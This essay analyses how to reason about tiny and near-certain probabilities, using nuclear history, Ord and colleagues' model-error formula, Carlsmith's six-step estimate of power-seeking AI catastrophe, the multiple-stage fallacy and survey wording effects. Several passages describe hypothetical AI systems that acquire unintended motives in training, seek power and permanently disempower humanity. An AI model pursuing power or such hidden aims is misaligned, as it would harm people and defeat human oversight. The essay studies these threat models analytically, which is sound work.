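Alexander supported his claim about bad technological predictions with three stories. In his version of the best known, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "the merest moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), *The Times* of 12 September 1933 reported Rutherford as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". "The merest moonshine" comes from *Nature*'s account four days later. Rutherford was talking about experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that they used far more energy than they released. In another report, he limited the remark to the means and knowledge available at the time.

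Rutherford's failed prediction about nuclear energy may not have been a sincere forecast. Backreaction describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as understanding the atom's energy and worrying that people would release it before they had learned to live in peace.

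Szilard thought of the right general mechanism within a day of Rutherford's remark, but nobody could have built a reactor from what he knew. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article dates his idea of a neutron chain reaction to 12 September 1933 and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942. When he had the idea, Szilard did not know which element would work, and his 1934 patent application relied partly on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist. Physicists did not discover uranium fission until the end of 1938.

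Wilbur Wright misjudged when people would fly, but he never called flight impossible. By his own later account, he told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, when he was discouraged about a machine he was still trying to build. The two of them flew in 1903. In the third story, the astronomer Joseph de Lalande declares the hot air balloon impossible shortly before the Montgolfier brothers fly one. He seems to have been dismissing winged flight, because in the usual English version of his words he goes on to calculate the enormous wings that a person would need, and a balloon needs no wings.

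Rutherford and Lalande were both roughly right that one method wouldn't work, but they were wrong, or are quoted as being wrong, about whether the goal was possible. Anyone who argues that superintelligence is impossible because today's language models have some limitation risks the same mistake, since engineers may build it another way.

These stories are a selected sample, because people repeat confident predictions that failed and forget the ones that held. For example, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775, and nobody has built one since. We therefore can't infer much from three failures about how often such claims fail, but they are still evidence against a rate as low as one in a million. If leading scientists and inventors had made 3,000 confident claims that some technology was impossible or far away, and only these three were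 wrong, the failure rate would be one in 1,000. A rate of one in a million would require three million such claims.

Enrico Fermi made a better forecast on the same subject than the one legend attributes to Rutherford. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that after the discovery of fission, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said 10%. Less than four years later, he built the first reactor. He had thought a chain reaction unlikely, but the logarithmic score would have given his forecast a penalty of only 2.3, compared with 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million.

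### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the worry about mistaken models into a formula. Suppose a scientific report concludes that some catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, and the reader wants the probability overall. Call the catastrophe X. It can happen in a world where the argument is sound or in a world where the argument is flawed, and these cases cannot overlap, so the two probabilities add up:

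P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is 1%. The first product is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. The report's figure has almost no effect on this total, which would fall by only about 0.01% if the figure were 10⁻¹² instead.

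| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |

The top row is Ord and colleagues' example. All three rows assume a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, which they consider optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though an error can kill a patient.

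Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. A calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The underlying theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies additional heat.

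The hardest number to supply is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true, so the reader is left with whatever they would have believed without the argument. In one of the paper's examples, the safety argument was flawed but its conclusion held. Physicists had calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of producing "strange matter" that might consume the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies so far, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

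The formula also shows how to justify a tiny probability. If one argument for safety has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and a second has the same chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate, that if they did not, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they were both stable and neutral, dense stars would already have shown the damage. The gain depends on the arguments being independent, because three arguments that all assume the same theory of gravity can fail together.

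### Tiny probabilities that hold up

Many small probabilities are plainly right despite the warning against overconfidence, such as the chance that one ticket out of a million wins a lottery. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks and take measures to prevent them. Very specific events also deserve tiny probabilities, even without any calculation. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives the example of Vladimir Putin slipping on a banana peel and dying next year. Nobody has a precise estimate of this probability, but everybody can be confident that it will not happen.

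Alexander explained such cases with a dartboard. A player needs great skill to be sure of hitting red when half the board is red, but no skill to be nearly sure of it when only a millionth of the board is blue. "Putin will die on a banana peel next year" covers a tiny fraction of possible futures, so a forecaster needs no skill to be nearly sure that it is false.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, describes an error in the opposite direction. A man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption, one so large that the ground collapses, in the next 50 years. It would be overconfident, Ed reasons, to be 99% sure that it won't, so he answers 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, or 0.007%, which makes Ed's figure 700 times too high. He has treated ignorance as if it were evidence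 for the eruption.

Ed could have caught the mistake without knowing any geology. A 5% chance every 50 years means about one eruption in 1,000 years, so there would have been around ten since the last ice age. The scientific figure corresponds to one in 700,000 years. The same mistake can also get into the model-error formula. Suppose there is a 1% chance that geologists have misunderstood Yellowstone, and somebody uses Ed's 5% as the probability of an eruption in that case. The total becomes 0.057%, eight times the scientific figure, and nearly all of it comes from a number that Ed made up. The estimate for the flawed case therefore needs evidence too.

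Ord and colleagues face a similar objection about dropping a pencil. No argument can prove with certainty that this won't destroy the world, so their method might seem to forbid it. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for deciding whether to drop the pencil, but not for estimating the probability of disaster. There, the obvious answer is that the probability is minute even if the argument for safety is flawed, since people have dropped pencils many times.

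From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that large systems often produce probabilities very near 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Similarly, as connections are added to a large random network, the probability that some path visits every point exactly once rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range. On this view, mathematics gives no reason to assign every frightening scenario a probability of at least 1%.

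The mathematics is right, but people also have to know which system they are looking at. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody has swapped the 40 coins for two-headed ones. The probability of 40 heads rises to about one in 1,000, roughly a billion times higher. Someone who knows that a network is far from the threshold, but has no idea on which side, should put the chance of a path at 50%. The essay reports a similar objection from the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who holds that a person's reasoning about a system is a small and fallible process, however large the system is. The essay argues in response that a well-supported pattern should stand until somebody produces contrary evidence or finds a definite flaw in the method. The designers of Castle Bravo could have made the same argument before the test, because nobody had pointed out their error about lithium.

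*From the New World* has even less historical evidence. It relies on the pattern that each industrial and scientific revolution ran into diminishing returns long before superintelligence. If there have been five such revolutions, the calculation behind the surgeons' rule of thumb allows an exception rate as high as 45%.

### What kind of claim "no superintelligence this century" is

Giving superintelligence a tiny probability of being built by 2100 resembles none of the cases where tiny probabilities hold up. There is no set of equally likely outcomes to count, as there is with a million lottery tickets. Superintelligence is also not a narrowly specified outcome like the banana peel example. The description leaves open who builds it, when, and by what method, so anyone who denies it will happen has to rule out all of those possibilities. Yellowstone has a geological record and nobody is working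 to make it erupt, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on building more capable AI.

A law of nature could justify a probability near zero, as it does for perpetual motion, but nobody has found such a law against superintelligence. Human brains show that matter can be arranged to produce human-level intelligence. This does not prove that anything can far exceed that level, but it makes a barrier exactly there look unlikely. A lasting ban, a world war or decades of stalled research could also prevent or delay superintelligence, but nobody can be sure at a million to one that at least one of them will happen.

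Suppose a sceptic has an argument that, if sound, means superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century. Suppose also that the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, which is generous when so many experts reject its conclusion, and that the chance of arrival is 50% if it is flawed. The overall probability is then about 2.5%. To keep it near one in a million, the sceptic would need less than a one-in-500,000 chance of being wrong about the argument.

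Extinction is a narrower event, so a lower probability is easier to defend. If the same sceptic again allows a 5% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and gives extinction a 1% probability in that case, the result is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That is below the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% but still 500 times one in a million. Somebody who expects superintelligence to arrive but puts extinction at one in a million needs strong reasons, with almost no chance of error, to think that superintelligence would be harmless or that people could contain it.

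An extremely low probability is easier to justify when the deadline is short. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030, eight years ahead at the time, was one in a million. A forecaster could reach that figure by allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of having badly misjudged the speed of AI progress, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction by 2030 in that case. Both numbers are open to dispute, but neither requires superhuman accuracy. The same forecaster would need far smaller numbers to defend one in a million for 2100, when AI will have had 70 more years to develop.

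### Near-certainty of doom

The same formula also limits how close to 1 an estimate can be. Suppose someone has an argument that, if sound, makes it 99.9% likely that superintelligence would cause human extinction. If they allow a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and put extinction at 50% in that case, their overall estimate is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 95%. The probability of survival rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and almost all of that 5% comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

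| Chance that the argument is flawed | Extinction, if 50% likely given a flaw | Extinction, if 10% likely given a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 84.9% | 72.9% |

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defend a claim of this sort. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they call this "an easy call". They think it is much harder to predict whether anyone will build it soon. To those who object that nobody can predict the future in such detail, they reply that a person can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Yudkowsky has long used chess to illustrate this. An amateur who plays the strongest chess program cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would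 play as well as it does, but can predict with near-certainty that the program will win.

An amateur can confidently predict losing to a strong chess program without predicting its moves, so a confident forecast of doom need not describe how the AI would cause it. But the amateur is relying on more than the program's strength. Such predictions have a track record, because chess programs have beaten people in a huge number of games, and the amateur knows that the program's goal is to win. Most of the argument about superintelligence is over what goals it would have, which can't be determined from its skill alone.

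Yudkowsky and Soares offer an argument about what a superintelligence would want. In one example, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The training rewards the behaviour, which many different motives could produce, such as a liking for bright colours, smooth movements or approving looks. If the AI became much cleverer, it would pursue whichever motives it had acquired, and few of them would be closely related to what people want. If nearly every set of motives that training could produce ends in disaster, the forecaster doesn't need to know which set the AI will have. This argument depends on the proportion of possible outcomes that are bad, so it fails if training makes the good ones more likely.

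The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, and he multiplies this with several other estimates to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or lasting human disempowerment. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by a MIRI researcher, replies that training on human approval teaches an AI to please people rather than to want what is good for them. For example, a model trained by slaveholders would learn to argue for slavery. The researcher thinks present models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real damage. Both positions are coherent, and no one has been able to test either on a superintelligence, which is a reason to give the barn argument much more than a 1% chance of being flawed.

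The essay also defends its side's confidence in a different way. It argues that the book's authors are stating a claim about the world and are not asking readers to be more than 90% sure of it. A reader who became as pessimistic as the authors after one short book would be making a mistake. The authors' own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

Such a search is evidence that the problem has no solution, but its strength depends on how often the search would have failed even if a solution existed. A small group working before anyone had built the systems in question might have failed half the time on a solvable problem. Since the search was bound to fail if there was no solution, the likelihood ratio is then two. That would raise the probability that the problem has no solution from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. Raising it from 50% to 99.9% would take a likelihood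 ratio of 999, so researchers would almost always have to have found a solution by now if one existed.

Other specialists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, know these arguments and give estimates no higher than 25%. Their estimates are not conditional on superintelligence arriving, so they are not directly comparable with a claim about what would happen if it did. Even so, estimates this low are hard to explain if the outcome is easy to predict, unless people like Hinton and Amodei have missed something that is obvious to MIRI.

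Allowing for error in the same way also weakens the case for confident optimism. If there is a 10% chance that Bentham's Bulldog's reasoning is flawed and a 50% chance of catastrophe in that case, his estimate rises from 2.6% to about 7%. The MIRI essay suggests he is arguably the more confident of the two sides, and it lists dangers that his stages leave out, such as people using an obedient superintelligence to commit atrocities. Extra routes to disaster support pessimism for the same reason that extra safety arguments supported the view that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, provided the routes do not all depend on one doubtful assumption.

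Near-certainty that superintelligence will cause human extinction is harder to justify than near-certainty that it would do so if built, because the first also requires that it be built. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of being built and a 95% chance of causing extinction if it is, the overall chance that it causes extinction is 76%. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for an international ban, and anyone who sees even a 1% chance that a lasting ban will prevent superintelligence cannot consistently put the chance of extinction from it above 99%. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves one chance in 10,000 for all the alternatives combined, including a ban, a technical barrier, a successful method of control and a mistake in his reasoning.

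## Estimates built by multiplying steps

Multiplying the chance that superintelligence arrives by the chance that it then causes extinction is the simplest case of a common forecasting method. The forecaster lists the events that would have to happen on the way to an outcome, gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

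The multiplication rule always holds if the probability used for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose Saturday and Sunday each have a 30% chance of rain. If the two days' weather is unrelated, the chance of rain on both days is 9%. If rain on Saturday raises the chance of rain on Sunday to 60%, the chance of rain on both days is 18%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied the method to AI in more detail than any earlier work. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each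 probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
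| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 20% doubt about incentives comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do the work instead. On the third step, Carlsmith expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, unless the systems hid their aims. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might well recover from damage on that scale and correct the problem.

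Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. Low values for every step gave a result of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest revisions can produce a change that large, since raising the two 40% factors to 57% is enough to double the product.

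### Where the reviewers diverged

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, and most of them gave their own estimates. The table shows estimates from Carlsmith and six reviewers, with the names of the steps shortened.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Safety hard | $1tn damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
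| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |

A forecaster's overall estimate can differ from the product of the steps. Kokotajlo's factors multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

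Soares's best-known figure is higher than the one in the table. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a shorter, three-step version of the argument, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even that was a bit too low.

Soares's six-step total is about three million times Thorstad's. His estimate is 900 times Thorstad's for the difficulty of building safe systems and 190 times for the loss of human power. Together these two steps account for a factor of 171,000, and the other four for only about 18. Very little of the gap comes from disagreement about whether people will be able to build the systems, which Thorstad thought more likely than Carlsmith did.

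Thorstad's 0.1% reflects his doubts about "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of this claim and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

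If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's third step lacks an important support. But a claim can be true even if nobody has established it. Someone who gives the strong version a 5% chance, and puts the third step at 40% if that version is true, should give the step at least 2%, which is 20 times Thorstad's figure. Raising the fifth step from 0.5% to 5% as well would bring his total to about one in 23,000, which is still very sceptical but 200 times his original estimate.

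On the loss of power, Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warning it got, as he thought it had wasted the coronavirus pandemic, a "10 trillion dollar warning shot" about biological risks. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had changed behaviour, and that an AI that killed 50 million people would probably lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He said he was considering a higher probability for this step, though, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might already be close to losing control.

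### How errors compound

Two totals can differ greatly even when no step has an extreme number. Garfinkel's and Lifland's estimates differ by at most a factor of five on each step, but Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's.

Suppose an estimate is the product of six numbers, each of which may be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all six errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. Independent errors partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the typical size of a sum of six independent errors is √6, or about 2.45, times the size of one error. The product is therefore typically wrong by a factor of 3 to the power of 2.45, or about 15.

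For example, a forecaster might think that each of six steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with the two values equally likely, independently for each step. These values are a factor of three below and above 30%. The six steps have 64 equally likely combinations of values.

| Steps at 90% | Probability of the outcome | Combinations out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 1 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6 |
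| 4 | 0.66% | 15 |
| 3 | 0.073% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0081% | 15 |
| 1 | 0.0009% | 6 |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Six moderately uncertain inputs can therefore produce an estimate anywhere from one in a million to more than 50%. XPT superforecasters who reasoned in steps like these could have differed by many orders of magnitude without disagreeing much about any one step, though we can't tell from their answers how they reached them.

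The rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each nine times the one below, and most of the combinations lie near the middle. With more steps, and errors of many different sizes, the logarithm of the product gets closer to a bell curve. This is because it is the sum of the steps' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards that shape (the central limit theorem). A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution. On an ordinary scale, most of its values are near zero and a few are much larger. The match is only approximate for probabilities because a product can get arbitrarily close to zero but cannot exceed 100%. If every step were certain, Carlsmith's 5% would rise only by a factor of about 19.

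### Silver's forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of one in 64, or 1.6%. He argued in part that the party wanted a reliable and electable candidate and would go to great lengths to avoid nominating Trump (reposted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, 2015).

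Trump survived the first four stages, and by then prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance. Silver's method would have given him 25%, because it gave the two remaining stages a 50% chance each. Grindley reported in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that, after Trump had in effect won, Silver wrote that his team had not just been unlucky but had "made a big mistake". Trump's win alone can't refute a forecast of 2%, since events with that probability should happen one time in 50. The way Silver built the forecast is better evidence of a mistake.

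Eliezer Yudkowsky named the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggested that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 facing the later stages, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already got through the earlier ones and was therefore probably a much stronger candidate than he had seemed.

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage. At the start, his chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, as Silver said. But each success makes it more likely that Trump is strong, so his chances of passing the six stages in turn are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. The product is 11%, about seven times the result of multiplying six 50% chances.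 After four successes, his chance of passing the last two stages is 72%, close to the market price.

Yudkowsky also argued that forecasters often treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it, and that they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that anyone unwilling to state high probabilities can make any outcome seem almost impossible by dividing it into enough stages. People who have learned to fear overconfidence are especially prone to this error. For example, a market price of 75% for Trump to win the nomination implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the party convention, and many readers would have found the 90% overconfident.

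Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith. If a person tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures. He also showed that the method can give a high probability of disaster if it is applied to survival instead. Someone could say that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster.

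Carlsmith accepted that the danger was real but replied that some claims do require many things to go right or wrong together. He gave the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Fear of multiplying too many steps is no reason to raise that prediction's probability. Putting everything into one step can also hide how many separate things have to happen. He advised looking for the causes that link the steps and making each one a premise. In Silver's case, that would have meant asking how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

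Carlsmith also objected that people might survive even if one of the three conditions in the survival argument failed. If they have a 20% chance in that case, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%. The survival argument can therefore have the same flaw that Soares found in arguments for low risk.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was still about 5%, not closer to Soares's 12.5%. The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence, because he was used to the longer one and deliberately made the numbers consistent. Soares tested himself in the opposite direction and got 69% from six steps and 77% from three, so even someone alert to the fallacy gave an estimate eight percentage points lower when using more steps.

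The fallacy cannot explain most of the spread between the reviewers. People who commit it would put about 50% on every step and end up near 1.6%. Thorstad's total is tens of thousands of times lower because he put 0.1% and 0.5% on two steps, far from 50%.

### Listing many routes

A forecaster can make the reverse mistake by listing many ways in which an outcome could happen. For independent routes, the chance that at least one of them leads to the outcome is:

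P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten independent routes to an outcome each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is under 10%. The difference between 1% and 5% is easy to miss when someone is judging a single unfamiliar scenario, but here it makes the total about four times as high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* compares this error to Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy.

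Psychologists had already found that dividing an event into parts changes its judged probability. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a "fault tree", a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree with three specific branches removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People had largely overlooked the causes missing from the diagram.

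In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results, called support theory. According to this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely because it brings more possibilities to mind. In one of their studies, participants estimated an average chance of 58% that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. When participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

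A longer list can make the total both higher and more accurate if it reminds people of real possibilities they had missed. In the car experiment, the people with the short list made the error. But a longer list can push the total too high if people give every item a few per cent because that seems modest, or if the routes overlap. For example, if engineered viruses, hacked weapons and mass manipulation all require a powerful AI that seeks to harm people, and the chance of such an AI is 20%, then the combined probability of a catastrophe by these routes cannot exceed 20%, however long the list becomes.

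### Bates and the argument that means mislead

The health economist Alex Bates argued that people who multiply steps have overestimated the risk from AI because they ignore their own uncertainty about each number. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest on AI forecasting, Bates surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic. Bates used a version of Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI would be invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe.

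The average answers to the six questions were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, the average was 23.2%. So splitting the question lowered the estimate by about a fifth, a modest effect compared with Silver's error. But respondents had just answered the separate questions, which may have kept their direct answers close to the product.

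Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. The results were spread much like those in the table of 64 combinations. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, and the essay's main conclusion was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

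The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the simulated results' odds and converting the average back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%. Bates considered either figure a poor substitute for the whole distribution and preferred the lower one. But if the simulated results describe one person's uncertainty about which world they live in, only the ordinary mean gives that person's probability of catastrophe. It multiplies the risk in each possible world by the chance of living in that world and adds up the products. The model-error formula does the same calculation with two worlds.

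Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two biased coins is tossed next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The chance of heads on the second toss is 50%, although neither coin has a 50% chance of heads. Bates's own results show that the overall probability can't be 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

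The table of 64 combinations has the same feature. Its median is 0.073%, and 57 of the 64 combinations lie below the mean of 1.6%. The forecaster should still pay 1.6 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the outcome happens. More than half of the mean comes from the single combination in which all six steps are at 90%. The forecaster could also have reached 1.6% without listing any combinations by giving each step a probability of 50%, the average of 10% and 90%. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about the steps spreads out the possible answers but leaves the probability of the outcome unchanged.

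The simulation also assumed independence by mixing answers from different people. Someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too, for the same underlying reason. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.65% to about 17%. In the example with 64 combinations, if all six steps were at 90% together or at 10% together, the mean would be 27% instead of 1.6%. (How to average the opinions of different people is a separate problem from one person's uncertainty.)

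Bates is right that a mean can leave out something important. In Scott Alexander's example, God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. The average is a poor guide to what people will see because it is an average number of civilisations, and the probability that there are any is still 50%.

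The spread also matters when people can learn more before they act. Bates compares this to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one incompetent electrician have a 50% chance, and all others have a 1% chance. If the overall chance is still 10%, there is about an 18% chance that this electrician wired the house. The fair price of insurance for the coming year is the same, but finding out who did the wiring is now very valuable, because the owner should replace bad wiring and can mostly ignore the danger otherwise.

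The spread also matters over longer periods. If the risk is 10% every year whoever did the wiring, the chance of at least one fire in five years is 41%. If 10% is instead the average across houses with good wiring and houses with bad wiring, the chance is only 22%, because most of the risk is in the badly wired houses. A forecaster therefore can't extend a yearly figure for AI risk over decades without first deciding how much of the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as how hard it is to build safe systems, and how much is about new chances of disaster each year.

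## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A differently worded question about the same event can produce a very different estimate. The XPT's organisers, who also surveyed 912 college graduates, found the largest measured effect. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The tournament's experts had given 6% and 3%.

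In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people from the same sample about the same events in a different format. They first showed respondents ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

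| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some retellings compare the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, but those figures are for different events. Within either row, the estimate drops by nearly six orders of magnitude.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes changed little, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the danger but almost no idea how large the danger is overall.

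### What the experiment changed

The follow-up changed several things at once. It replaced percentages with "1 in X" and added examples, some of them extremely rare events. Respondents had also answered a survey on the subject before, so they may have given it more thought the second time.

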